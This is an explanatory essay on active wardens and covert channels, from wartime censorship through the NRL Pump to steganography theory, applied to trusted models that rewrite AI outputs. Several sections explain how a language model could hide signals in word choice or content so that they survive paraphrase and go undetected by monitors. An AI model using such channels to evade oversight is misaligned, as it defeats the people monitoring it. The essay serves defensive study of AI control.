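# Active wardens and traffic normalizers, and what they teach about rewriting AI outputs

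## Prisoners, wardens and hidden channels

An active warden is an overseer who changes messages in transit to remove anything hidden in them while keeping the open message usable. The term comes from steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. The open message is called the carrier. A hidden channel, or covert channel, is a way of passing information that the system's rules do not allow or that its overseer cannot see. Since the late 1990s, engineers have built machines that do a similar job on internet traffic, and since 2023, researchers have tried language models in a similar role, rewriting text from other models.

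### The censor's edit

People did this work by hand long before anyone had a theory of it. In the best-known story, a wartime censor changed a cable from "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and sent it on. Soon he saw a reply asking, "is father dead or deceased?" Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* (1996) places the censor in the US post office during the Second World War, but the story is older. Futility Closet's *Followup* (2016) quotes it from the *American Printer* of June 5, 1917, where the cable goes from Sweden to New York through British censorship. Kahn's history of secret writing, *The CodeBreakers*, also traces it to the First World War. The exchange may never have happened, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

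The censor kept the news of a death but removed the sender's choice of word. If the two correspondents had agreed that "dead" meant one thing and "deceased" another, that choice held one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and the edit overwrote it. A grieving relative has little reason to ask which of two synonyms the sender used, so the reply suggests that the wording mattered. The censor had set out to disrupt a code and, by accident, found evidence that one existed. The edit also revealed to the correspondents that somebody was changing their words, and they could still use the cable to ask again or try something else.

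The edited cable still arrived that day and still said that a father was dead, not merely ill. A code that relies on the facts of a message rather than its wording will survive any faithful paraphrase. Kahn's history has an example of each kind. During the First World War, a German message was disguised as a press cable, with the initial letters of its words spelling out a report that General Pershing had sailed. Almost any rewording would have destroyed that report. In 1915, two German spies posing as Dutch businessmen wired large cigar orders from English ports, in which 5,000 Coronas for Newcastle might mean that five cruisers were there. A censor who changed "Coronas" to "cigars" and rearranged the sentence would have left the naval report intact, because the number and the town carried it. To destroy it, he would have had to change the order itself, and if the order had been genuine,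 the tobacconist would have received the wrong goods. The two men were caught because a censor became suspicious of how many cigars the coastal towns were ordering and asked for a check.

American censors in the Second World War looked for changes that an honest correspondent could accept. According to Kahn, they replaced loose stamps in letters with others of the same total value but different number and denomination. They swapped blank paper for fresh sheets in case it held invisible ink, and in New York they once shifted the hands on a shipment of watches. They barred flower orders from naming the kind of flower or the day of delivery, and left both to the florist. Each measure separated what the customer needed from what a spy could use. That separation did not always hold, and later in the war the United States and Britain stopped editing flower orders and prohibited most international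 ones.

Detection was the alternative, and it worked poorly for messages hidden in language. Kahn reports that examiners often could not tell whether an awkward or misspelled letter concealed a message. They usually had only one specimen, and early in the war the rules allowed them no more than half an hour on it. If nobody could solve a suspicious letter, the censors had no proof and were not supposed to mutilate it, though they sometimes did so to destroy any hidden message. Ordinary listeners did no better. About a year before Pearl Harbor, a military intelligence officer used a nationwide radio interview with the boxer Max Baer to hide a report that the liner *Queen Elizabeth* was sailing for Halifax with hundreds of aircraft. Only the people he had told beforehand noticed.

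An overseer who edits messages doesn't have to make that judgment. The censor in the 1917 version had only a "hunch" about the word "dead", but that was enough to act on, because substituting a synonym does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Editing innocent people's messages usually does them at least a little harm, though. The wartime censors also deleted the X's that lovers put at the foot of their letters.

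### Simmons's prisoners

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, gave the subject its standard form in 1983. In his prisoners' problem, two accomplices are about to go to widely separated cells. They may write to each other, but only through trustees who work for the warden, and the warden will pass on only what he can read in full. He allows the letters because he hopes to trick at least one of the prisoners into accepting a message that he has forged or altered. The prisoners expect this, and will write only if each can check that a letter came from the other. They need authentication without secrecy, like a seal that proves who wrote a letter but leaves it open for anyone to read.

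Later retellings tend to drop the forgery. In Anderson's version, the prisoners, now named Alice and Bob, must hide their escape plan in innocent-looking text because the warden, Willy, will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted. This is closer to the censor's problem, but it leaves out how authentication limits editing. Simmons's warden can read letters and refuse to deliver them, but if he changes "dead" to "deceased" in an authenticated letter, the receiver will reject it as a forgery. An overseer who rewrites messages needs them to be unauthenticated, or needs receivers who accept his own authentication.

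The prisoners get around the warden through the seal that authenticates their messages. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that to send *m* bits of message with *r* bits of authentication, the sender has to transmit at least *m* + *r* bits. The extra *r* bits tell the receiver nothing new, but they make most possible messages invalid, so a forger who guesses will usually fail. In his example, the message is a 48-bit number followed by sixteen zeros, and the sender encrypts the whole string so that nobody can cut off the zeros and attach them to something else. Of the 2^64 strings of that length, only 2^48 end in the required zeros, so a forger who picks an encrypted string at random succeeds about once in 2^16, or 65,536, attempts.

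The warden (Simmons calls him the "host", for reasons related to arms control) holds a key that unscrambles these messages but not the key that makes them. He opens each one, finds the number he expected and the sixteen zeros, and correctly concludes that there is nothing else inside. But if two different scrambled strings open to the same message, the sender can choose which one to transmit, and a receiver who can tell them apart learns one bit from the choice. The warden gets the same number either way. With more than two versions of each message, the choice can carry more bits.

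Simmons named this the subliminal channel because the warden cannot detect it even though it exists in the open. In the 1983 scheme, each hidden bit used up one bit of authentication, which doubled a forger's chance of success. Digital signatures, which let anyone confirm who sent a message, had more room for hidden bits. In two signature schemes that appeared later, about a third of the transmitted bits served neither the message nor its authentication, so they could carry a secret as long as the open message without weakening the authentication.

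Like the seal, the telegram can carry the same message in more than one form, and the correspondents signal by choosing between "dead" and "deceased". An overseer could close that channel by imposing a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each meaning, which leaves the sender nothing to choose. Each message would then have exactly one valid seal, and a telegram would have one approved way to announce a death.

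*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes the prison story as a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified, the verification of nuclear arms treaties. Each superpower wanted sensors in the other's facilities that would report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their locations. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The reports would have carried digital signatures, and a signature with room for extra data could have carried the locations too.

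Ten bits can identify one silo in a thousand, so a channel far too narrow for a sentence could still have exposed a missile. It therefore matters how much of the channel a warden leaves open, as well as how much he destroys. The usual measure is residual capacity, the rate at which hidden information can still pass after the warden has acted. The shorter the secret, the lower the tolerable rate.

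### Kinds of warden, kinds of channel

Anderson distinguished passive wardens from active ones, and the field still uses his distinction. A passive warden reads messages and reports or blocks them, but does not change them. An active warden changes them to try to strip out every possible hidden message, whether or not he has found one. The censor who asked about the cigars was acting as a passive warden, and the one who rewrote the telegram was acting as an active one. Altering messages gives the warden more power, but some secrets are so bound up with their carrier that he cannot remove them without spoiling it.

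*Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues, 2018) defines a malicious warden as a type of active warden who may interfere with legitimate communication with impunity, for instance by impersonating one of the parties. Anderson and Petitcolas recount a case from 1586, in which English agents who had broken the cipher of Mary, Queen of Scots, forged a postscript to her letter to the chief conspirator against Elizabeth I. The postscript asked for the names of the six gentlemen who were to carry out the assassination. The agents got the names, and the arrests followed. By this definition, Simmons's original warden was also malicious, at least in intention, because he wanted to alter the mail to deceive the prisoners rather than to clean it. The label describes what a warden is free to do to the correspondents, whether or not his cause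 is good.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference document for people who write internet standards, defines a covert channel as a system feature that two cooperating parties use to pass information against the system's security policy, although its architects neither designed nor intended it for that use. In a covert storage channel, one party writes something, directly or indirectly, in a place that the other later reads. In a covert timing channel, one party varies its own use of a shared resource, and the other observes the effect on how quickly the system responds. For messages, a storage channel carries the signal in their content, and a timing channel carries it in when they are sent.

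A warden who deals with one of these may leave the other untouched. Replacing "dead" with "deceased" doesn't disrupt a code that depends on the hour the cable arrives. According to Kahn, the American censors worried that a listener's request for a particular song could tell a waiting submarine that a convoy was sailing that day, so they made radio stations hold mailed requests for an irregular, unspecified time before playing them. The song still played, but the requester could no longer use the day it played as a signal.

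### Packets, model text and the trusted rewriter

Computers on a network exchange data under a protocol, a set of rules for what each side may send and how the other side should interpret it. They split the data into small units called packets. Each packet starts with a header, which holds delivery information such as the addresses of the sender and receiver, followed by the content. Some parts of a header are unused, reserved for future purposes, or present only as padding. The sender can often fill these parts with anything and the packet will still arrive, so they can be used to hide a message. A traffic normalizer is a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites packets so that they have only one interpretation. Mazurczyk and colleagues give setting these spare bits to zero as a typical normalizer rule.

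A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a range of likely continuations. Several continuations are usually acceptable at each step, so a page of text involves hundreds of choices like the one between "dead" and "deceased". If a model, or a person who had tampered with it, used some of those choices to signal to another program or to an accomplice outside, a human reader would see an ordinary answer.

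One proposed defence is a trusted rewriter, a language model that restates another model's output before anyone receives it and is assumed not to cooperate with the sender. Unconditional rewriting restates every message, as the censors replaced loose stamps without considering what each one might mean. Detector-gated rewriting restates only the messages that a detector flags, roughly as the censor with the hunch did, so anything the detector misses reaches the recipient unchanged.

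A model that rewrites AI output is in much the same position as the warden. It reads everything before the receiver does, and it can change the words because ordinary model text isn't sealed. But a normalizer works from a protocol that specifies which header bits are spare, and no such document exists for an English paragraph. The rewriter has to judge which differences in wording are incidental and which are part of the answer, and it would treat the number and town in the spies' cigar orders as content to preserve. Calling the rewriter "trusted" also assumes that it isn't working for the other side, which the wartime authorities could more easily assume about their censors.

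## Limiting leakage instead of abolishing it, 1973 to 1996

### Lampson's confinement problem

In the early 1970s, people often shared a computer, and one person's program could run on another person's data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use such a program without it passing his data to its owner. A customer who gets wrong answers can use them to claim his money back, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson wanted to confine the program so that it could send information only to the customer who called it.

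The program can leak data in obvious ways, such as saving it in a file for its owner to collect or sending him a message. It can also leak data in the course of ordinary service. The owner needs a copy of the bill, so the program can hide data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. The program can also vary how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, and a second program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Other users' work disturbs that signal, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get a message through reliably as long as the program's effect on the machine isn't zero.

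Total isolation would stop all of these leaks. Lampson considered a rule that a confined program may not call any other program, but rejected it as impractical. Even reading a file or taking a turn on the processor involves the supervisor, now called the operating system. The customer therefore has to trust the supervisor, and its designers have to find and block every channel it offers. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

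Lampson proposed masking for channels like the bill and the load on the machine. The customer decides both in advance, and the supervisor makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Masking standardizes a program's behaviour, much as a canonical form standardizes wording. Lampson thought enforcement was "conceptually straightforward" but possibly expensive. For a customer who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the channels' capacity instead.

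According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close the channels through files and bills with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the ones through system load seemed likely to slow the machine unreasonably. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that advanced only with its own activity, so that it couldn't detect others slowing the machine. Lipner wasn't sure this was possible, because users can also tell the time outside the computer.

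### A permitted rate

The US Department of Defense made the cheaper option official. It published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983 and adopted a slightly changed version as a standard in December 1985. The strictest grades were for multilevel systems, which hold information at several levels of secrecy for users who may not all see it. One section of the criteria, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets targets for residual capacity:

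- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as "high", and a multilevel system should not contain it. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the guideline's writers thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device produced output.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Such channels were often deeply embedded in the design, and slowing them further could cost a lot.
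- Above one bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to audit the channel wherever possible, meaning that it can record events that reveal the channel's use.

Channels between 1 and 100 bits per second could remain, with auditing as the safeguard, where removing them would slow the system too much. The whole scheme is justified by the burden that removing channels would place on legitimate users, but the exact numbers have less justification. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, concedes that the values of 1 and 0.1 bits per second are "not justified based on any specific policy".

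Gligor calculated the rates of two channels in Secure Xenix, a Unix-like operating system, running on an IBM desktop computer. In one, a program signalled by filling or freeing space in a table of files in use, which gave about 47.6 bits per second. In the other, it signalled by whether a directory was empty, which gave about 0.5 bits per second. The table channel was below the "high" mark but should be slowed if possible. The directory channel was slow enough to tolerate, but fast enough that it should be audited.

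These calculations assume ideal conditions for the leak, with no noise and no other programs running. In practice, other programs can reduce a channel's rate by as much as three-quarters, but an evaluator can't count on them running. The criteria were more lenient about combinations of channels, since evaluators did not have to consider that somebody might use several slow ones at once.

Auditing also offered limited protection. The criteria required systems to be able to audit channels but didn't require anyone to do it, and the requirement applied mostly to storage channels. Gligor explains that the same system calls can serve innocent work and hidden signalling, so a record of them may not distinguish the two. An auditor also usually can't tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. The auditor is a passive warden and faces the same difficulty as Kahn's letter examiners.

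Changing the system's behaviour sometimes worked better, with little effect on performance. Many systems numbered running programs consecutively, so a program could tell from a gap in the numbers whether another program had started a new one. That channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Gligor reports that assigning the numbers at random can make its rate negligible with almost no loss of performance. A method called "fuzzy time", which randomized the relation between a program's clock and real time, slowed one system by only 5 to 6 percent.

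### The Pump

Networks made the problem harder, because even permitted traffic needs replies. Under the usual rule for multilevel systems, the Bell-LaPadula model, a program may not read information above its own level or write to a level below. A low-security system, Low, may therefore send data up to a high-security one, High, but it needs an acknowledgement to know whether each message has arrived. Hostile code planted on High can signal secrets to Low by varying how quickly it sends these acknowledgements.

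Without acknowledgements, Low might delete data that High never received. Sending them at fixed intervals would close the channel, but the interval would have to allow for High at its slowest. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a compromise at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their device sits between the two systems and works as follows:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump and waits for an acknowledgement.
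2. The Pump puts the message in a buffer, a temporary store with room for *n* messages.
3. After a random delay, the Pump acknowledges the message, and Low can delete its copy and send the next one.
4. The Pump separately delivers the stored messages to High, deleting each one when High acknowledges it.
5. The Pump averages the last *m* of High's response times and uses the result to set the average delay in step 3.

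Low receives replies from the Pump rather than from High, and their timing follows High's recent average speed instead of each individual response. Wartime censors used a similar idea when they held back listeners' song requests for irregular lengths of time, although they didn't need to keep the requests flowing at the right speed.

The average acknowledgment time affects both security and performance. If the Pump acknowledged messages faster than High accepted them, the buffer would fill. Low would then wait for High to free a space, so High could again control the timing of Low's acknowledgments. If the Pump acknowledged messages too slowly, both systems would be idle. Kang and Moskowitz therefore tried to keep the Pump's average acknowledgment time close to High's.

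They also drew the random delay from an exponential distribution, in which longer delays become steadily less likely but none is impossible. If the delay had a fixed maximum, High could hold up a reply for longer than that, and Low would know that the extra wait was deliberate. A real device would have to cap the delay, though the cap could be very long.

A simple case shows how much an unprotected system can leak. Suppose High can make each acknowledgement arrive after either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Every sequence of signals lasting *k* milliseconds starts with a short one, leaving *k* − 1 milliseconds, or a long one, leaving *k* − 2. The number of sequences is therefore *N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − 1) + *N*(*k* − 2), the rule that produces the Fibonacci numbers, and it grows by a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond. The limit on leakage is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, which *A Case Study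 of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) gives as 0.69 bits per millisecond, or about 690 bits per second. With more possible delays, the limit rises towards 1,000 bits per second.

In their 1993 analysis, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak through the Pump at 1/*n* of that upper limit, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds, provided that the average covers at least *n* responses. In this example, a buffer of 100 messages would reduce the limit to 10 bits per second, and one of 1,000 would reduce it to the official target of 1. They expected honest users to lose almost no speed, because Low can't usefully send messages faster than High accepts them.

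In *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues tested the Pump at the University of Arizona against a plain device that stored and forwarded messages. The plain device leaked about 33 bits per second. The Pump carried 10 to 12 percent less data, typically around 9 kilobytes per second instead of 10. This slowdown doesn't contradict the prediction for honest users, because the researchers measured it while High was delaying its replies to send a signal. They agreed that the Pump leaked substantially less, but objected that nobody had proved how much less, since Kang and Moskowitz had analysed three ways of exploiting it and there might be others.

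Ogurtsov and colleagues proposed a Quantized Pump, whose leakage limit was easier to establish. Its high side sends its low side exactly one bit every *T* seconds, which sets whether the low side raises or lowers the rate of acknowledgements by a fixed step. If no other information crosses, High can leak at most 1/*T* bits per second, whatever strategy it uses. This version matched the plain device's speed but needed a larger buffer because it reacted slowly when High stopped accepting data. For a sender with a top speed of 100 kilobytes per second, steps of 10 kilobytes per second and one bit every ten seconds, the buffer would have to hold 5.5 megabytes. A separate design, with a one-way optical link between the networks, eliminated the channel but could lose data whenever its buffer overflowed.

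The original Pump was also harder to build than to analyse. Kang and colleagues described two prototypes in 1996. One relied on acknowledgements from High's network software, which confirmed only that the data had reached the machine. The Pump could therefore delete a message before the receiving program had stored it, and the message could be lost. The other avoided this problem but was slow because it wrote every message to disk. A later history by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck reports that the laboratory built the Pump but had difficulties with manufacturing and certification.

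### When the secret is short

Limiting leakage to 1 bit per second protects a long document much better than a password or a key. A 128-bit key, a common size for encryption, takes 128 seconds to leak at that rate and 1.28 seconds at 100 bits per second. The table compares these times with those for the ten-bit number of a Minuteman silo and a one-megabyte file.

| Leak rate | 10-bit silo number | 128-bit key | 1-megabyte file |
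|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 0.1 seconds | 1.28 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | 10 seconds | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 93 days |
| 0.1 bits per second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 21 minutes 20 seconds | 2.5 years |

Even a channel too slow to require auditing could leak the key in less than half an hour, and the key might unlock far more than a megabyte of data. Wendzel and Keller's *Design and Implementation of an Active Warden Addressing Protocol Switching Covert Channels* (2012) made the same point about network channels, where a few hundred bits per second is enough to leak passwords or selected records.

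The table assumes a steady rate, but official limits on capacity don't guarantee one, because capacity is a long-run average. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) shows how this average can mislead. In one example, the first bit takes one tick of a clock to send, the second two, the third four, and so on, so sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the channel has zero capacity, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasted one second, it would deliver the ten-bit silo number in about 17 minutes, while the 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. The paper also describes a channel that has zero capacity because it sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards.

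Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. The people responsible for a system would decide what message length, leak time and accuracy they could tolerate. A ten-bit secret that leaks in a second may call for a different response from one that takes a week, and a garbled version may be harmless. Moskowitz and Kang suggested tightening the criterion for more sensitive secrets, but set no standard values. In the 1993 guide, Gligor had already advised evaluators to analyse channels that work only for a limited time if they could leak a large volume of data, but this would not cover a channel that leaks only a short key.

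The main defence of a permitted rate of leakage is that nobody had a practical way to reach zero. Moskowitz and Kang argued that many useful high-security systems could never eliminate hidden channels, and DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, later accepted that doing so would have significant operational costs. Moskowitz and Kang also argued that the Pump makes even very short messages difficult to send quickly. High has to slow down to fill the buffer, but this raises the average response time and delays later acknowledgements. In one of the strategies they analysed, a single clear signal takes at least as long as 2*m* + 1 of the fastest acknowledgements, where *m* is the number of responses averaged. If *m* is 1,000 and each acknowledgement takes a millisecond, the signal takes about two seconds. That delay would seriously hinder copying a file, but would matter much less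 for sending a silo number.

The Quantized Pump offers a firmer guarantee because its limit on leakage applies from the start, not just in the long run. To keep a 128-bit key from leaking in full for a year, it could allow only about one bit every three days. With the same sender and steps as before, the buffer would then grow from 5.5 megabytes to about 135 gigabytes, and the pump could adjust to a change in High's speed only once every three days.

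## The theory of a warden who alters messages, 1988 to 2011

### A warden who supplies the randomness

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed a way to close Simmons's subliminal channel almost completely, whereas the Pump, five years later, only narrowed a different hidden channel. In Simmons's channel, a sender signals by choosing among equally valid seals. Desmedt's warden helps make the seal, so the sender no longer decides which one is used. Desmedt called him an active warden and credited Simmons with a similar idea for analogue signals.

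The scheme replaces a fixed seal with a short conversation. The sender's message goes to the receiver through the warden, and the receiver then asks questions that only somebody with the sender's secret key can answer. Each round works as follows:

1. The sender picks a number, disguises it mathematically and sends the result to the warden.
2. The warden checks that it has the right form, combines it with a random number of his own, and passes on the combination.
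3. The receiver replies with a random string of yes-or-no choices, which determines what the sender must now prove.
4. The sender works out an answer from her secret key and the number she picked in step 1.
5. The warden checks the answer, adjusts it to match the random number he added, and passes it on.
6. The receiver checks that the answer fits what he received in step 2.

A clock face shows why the sender can't signal through this exchange. Suppose she chooses an hour from 1 to 12, and the warden moves the hand forward by a random number of hours, from 0 to 11, before the receiver sees it. Whatever she chose, all twelve hours are equally likely to arrive, so the receiver learns nothing about her choice from the one he sees. The warden later moves her answer forward by the same amount, so the two still agree. Desmedt's scheme hides the sender's choice in the same way, but by multiplying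 large numbers.

The receiver's questions could also carry a message, in the other direction. The warden can't choose the questions alone, because he might pick ones that he could answer and then impersonate the sender. Desmedt had the warden and the receiver choose them together, so that neither controls the result. The warden picks a random string and commits to it without revealing it, and the receiver then sends a string of his own. The warden combines the two strings, sends the result to the sender as the question, and reveals his own string so that the receiver can check it.

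Simmons's original warden wanted to forge letters, and Desmedt's scheme allows for such a warden. The receiver has to trust the warden only not to help set up a hidden channel. The scheme also avoids the usual conflict between authentication and editing, because the warden changes the proof of who wrote the letter but not its text. A sender could therefore still signal by choosing between "dead" and "deceased".

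A few smaller leaks remained. The sender could deliberately spoil a round, and the receiver would learn one bit when the warden stopped the exchange. Desmedt didn't count this as subliminal, because the warden would notice and could punish her, and the receiver couldn't be sure that she was responsible. She could also hide a little information in her public key, the published number that others use to check her proofs, but the key stays the same from one message to the next. Desmedt left leaks through timing to Simmons's earlier methods. He suggested that the host country could act as warden for treaty sensors, or for international banks that governments barred from encrypting their messages.

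### What a warden may change

Ordinary letters, pictures and programs have no such protocol, so the warden has to alter the carrier. Anderson gave two conditions under which the warden can block a channel completely, even when the correspondents share a secret key. The warden's model of the communication must be at least as good as theirs, and the open content must be fully separable from whatever carries the hidden message. The warden can then replace the hidden part with noise.

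Anderson's example of such a warden was a software pirate. A program can often do the same job with different sequences of instructions, so its author can mark a copy by choosing among them. A pirate who knows all the alternatives can swap them at random, which removes the mark and leaves a working program. If the author uses an alternative that the pirate doesn't know, that part of the mark survives.

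Anderson and Petitcolas related these alternatives to data compression. If two texts mean the same thing, a compression program that preserves only meaning needs to keep just one of them, as does a warden who imposes a canonical form. The room for hidden messages is then at most the difference in size between a compressed version that preserves every detail and one that preserves only the meaning.

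Many carriers don't divide into separate groups of equivalents. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a series of images in which each looks identical to the next, but the first and last are clearly different. A warden could swap any image for its neighbour without anyone noticing, but he couldn't replace the whole series with one standard image. Without a canonical form to substitute, he can only add a limited amount of distortion.

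That limit depends on what legitimate users will tolerate, an idea that network researchers later developed as minimal requisite fidelity. In the prison story, Anderson and Petitcolas suggest that a warden might violate a prisoner's human rights by distorting his messages too much without hard evidence against him.

The tolerance can be large enough for a warden to damage a hidden mark. Anderson and Petitcolas attacked copyright marks in digital sound by deleting a few of the samples, the individual measurements that make up a recording, and duplicating a similar number of others. The resulting shifts in timing were enough to put a typical marking scheme out of sync with the recording. They and their laboratory colleagues couldn't hear the change when it affected one sample in 8,000 of a pure tone, or one in 500 of classical music. With more careful processing, they could alter one in 500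 of a pure tone and one in 50 of speech without hearing a difference.

The sender benefits from the same tolerance. She and the warden can both add a certain amount of noise to a picture without spoiling it, but she can use a secret key to choose which bits to change. He doesn't know which bits she chose, so he can only slow the channel down by making random changes.

A warden can do his job only because real compression is imperfect. Anderson imagined a method that could compress text perfectly. Every random string would then decompress into a sensible letter, including a string that was really an encrypted message. The warden would have to pass that letter, because it would contain nothing except content.

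### Detection and robustness

None of this says how well a hidden message avoids detection. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated that as a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it came from a source of innocent messages or from one that hides something. If *C*(*x*) is the probability that the innocent source produces message *x*, and *S*(*x*) the probability that the other one does, Cachin measures the gap between them by their relative entropy:

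*D* = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ [*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)]

The sum covers every possible message. If the two sources behave identically, *D* is zero and the warden can only guess. Otherwise, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender will miss a guilty one with a probability of at least 2^−*D*. When *D* is 0.1, he misses her at least 93 percent of the time. That minimum shrinks as she sends more messages. Over 100 independent messages, each with a *D* of 0.1, it falls to 2^−10, or about one in a thousand.

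The calculation requires a known distribution of innocent messages, which nobody has for the text that language models write. Cachin warned that everything depended on how well the assumed distribution matched real data. For example, under his definition an encrypted message is perfectly hidden if innocent mail consists of random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

Making only small changes doesn't guarantee that a hidden message will go undetected either. In one of Cachin's examples, innocent messages are random strings of bits that always contain an even number of ones. The sender replaces the first bit with an encrypted bit and adjusts the last bit so that the number of ones is odd. She changes at most two bits, and the warden can't read the secret, but he can catch her every time by counting the ones.

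Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), also compared hidden messages with innocent ones, but assumed that the warden had limited computing power. The warden may first collect as many innocent messages as he likes. He then gives secrets of his choosing to a source that either hides them in its messages or ignores them and sends innocent messages of the same length. The system is secure if no efficient warden can distinguish the two cases noticeably better than by guessing. The definition covers when each bit is sent as well as its value, so it includes the timing channels that Desmedt had set aside.

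Hopper and colleagues proved that secure systems exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption also used in most of modern cryptography. The sender must also be able to draw fresh innocent messages whenever she needs them. They considered this second condition the weakest point, because a person can't write an independent second version of the same letter, and a real warden could exploit that.

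They defined robustness, the ability to survive alteration, through a separate contest. The warden changes the messages and wins if the receiver can no longer recover the secret, whether or not the warden suspected one. The contest must limit his changes, because otherwise he could replace every message with a new one drawn from the innocent distribution and destroy anything hidden.

A warden can destroy a hidden message that he could never have detected. Desmedt's random numbers, for example, wipe out Simmons's subliminal channel. A copyright mark is the reverse case. Everyone may know that a film carries one, and it still works as long as a pirate can't make it unreadable. Because hidden content can remain even when the warden can't detect it, altering a message and then finding nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that the content is gone.

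In the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford calculated how much hidden information can get past a warden who may replace each message with an acceptable substitute but can't drop or reorder messages. Let δ be the largest share of innocent messages that any single substitute could acceptably replace. If δ is 1, the warden can send the same substitute every time, and no hidden information gets through. If δ is smaller, a system that has to withstand every warden with that δ can carry at most log₂(1/δ) hidden bits per message.

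Suppose prisoners' letters each report one of four equally common family events, and the warden may reword them freely but not change the event. Any letter can stand in for a quarter of the others, so δ is 1/4 and the limit is 2 bits per letter. The choice of event supplies those 2 bits, so rewording can't remove them.

### Partial noise and full replacement

*Perfectly Secure Steganography* models an active warden as a noisy channel and limits the distortion that the warden and the sender can each introduce. The simplest such channel flips each bit with a fixed probability *p*. MacKay introduces it in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* with the example of a faulty disk drive, and the same model describes a warden who flips carrier bits at random.

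A channel's capacity, according to the lecture notes *Information Theory* (2013), is the most information that its output can give about its input, if the sender uses the best mix of inputs. Here, the best mix is equal numbers of zeros and ones. Each received bit is then equally likely to be a zero or a one, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty comes from the warden, since even somebody who knew what the sender had transmitted wouldn't know whether he had flipped it. His share is

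*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

and the capacity is what remains, 1 − *H*(*p*). If he flips one bit in ten, *H*(*p*) is about 0.47, so each carrier bit can still deliver about 0.53 bits of hidden message. At *p* = 0.5 the capacity is zero, because the receiver sees a coin toss whatever the sender transmitted. Flipping more than half the bits is counterproductive. A warden who flips every one has destroyed nothing, since the receiver can flip them all back.

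A warden can reach *p* = 0.5 by replacing every bit with a random one, because about half of the replacements will match the original by chance. If he replaces only some of the bits, he flips about half of those. The table gives the remaining capacity and the length of carrier needed to leak a 128-bit key, assuming the sender uses the channel as efficiently as theory allows.

| Share of carrier bits replaced | Chance of a flip, *p* | Hidden bits per carrier bit | Carrier bits needed for a 128-bit key |
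|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.92 | 140 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 240 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 680 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.029 | 4,400 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.007 | 17,700 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | No length is enough |

Replacing 90 percent of the bits removes more than 99 percent of the capacity, yet the key still fits into about 2.2 kilobytes of carrier. A real sender would need somewhat more carrier, because efficient coding works best over long messages. The table's figures apply only if the receiver can't tell which bits were replaced. If he could, he would ignore them and read the untouched 10 percent, which would give him about 14 times as much capacity.

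Noise does particular damage to senders who take extra care to avoid detection. Anderson and Petitcolas discussed encoding each hidden bit in whether a group of carrier bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The sender can then flip whichever bit in the group will be least noticeable. But any odd number of further flips in the group reverses the hidden bit. A warden who flips 10 percent of the carrier bits will reverse about 24 percent of the hidden bits if the groups have three members, and about 45 percent if they have ten.

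### Channels without a secret key

If the sender and receiver share a secret key, they can keep the warden from knowing where to add noise, but if they don't, he knows as much as the receiver about where a message might be. In 1996 Anderson showed that two people with no shared secret could still communicate covertly past a passive warden by using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the receiver can decrypt it. An active warden could defeat Anderson's basic scheme by forcing every group of carrier bits to the same value, and Anderson left open whether any other scheme could withstand such a warden.

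Two responses appeared in 1998. Anderson and Petitcolas proposed that the sender choose a short key and reveal it only after her message had arrived, by a route the warden couldn't censor, such as a remark on the radio. The warden would have to make his changes before he knew where they would damage the hidden message. Craver's *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* used a "supraliminal" channel, whose content the warden can see but can't modify. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, by Craver, Li and Yu, gives the subject of a picture as an example, because it survives a lot of added noise. The towns and quantities in the German spies' cigar orders survived rewording for a similar reason.

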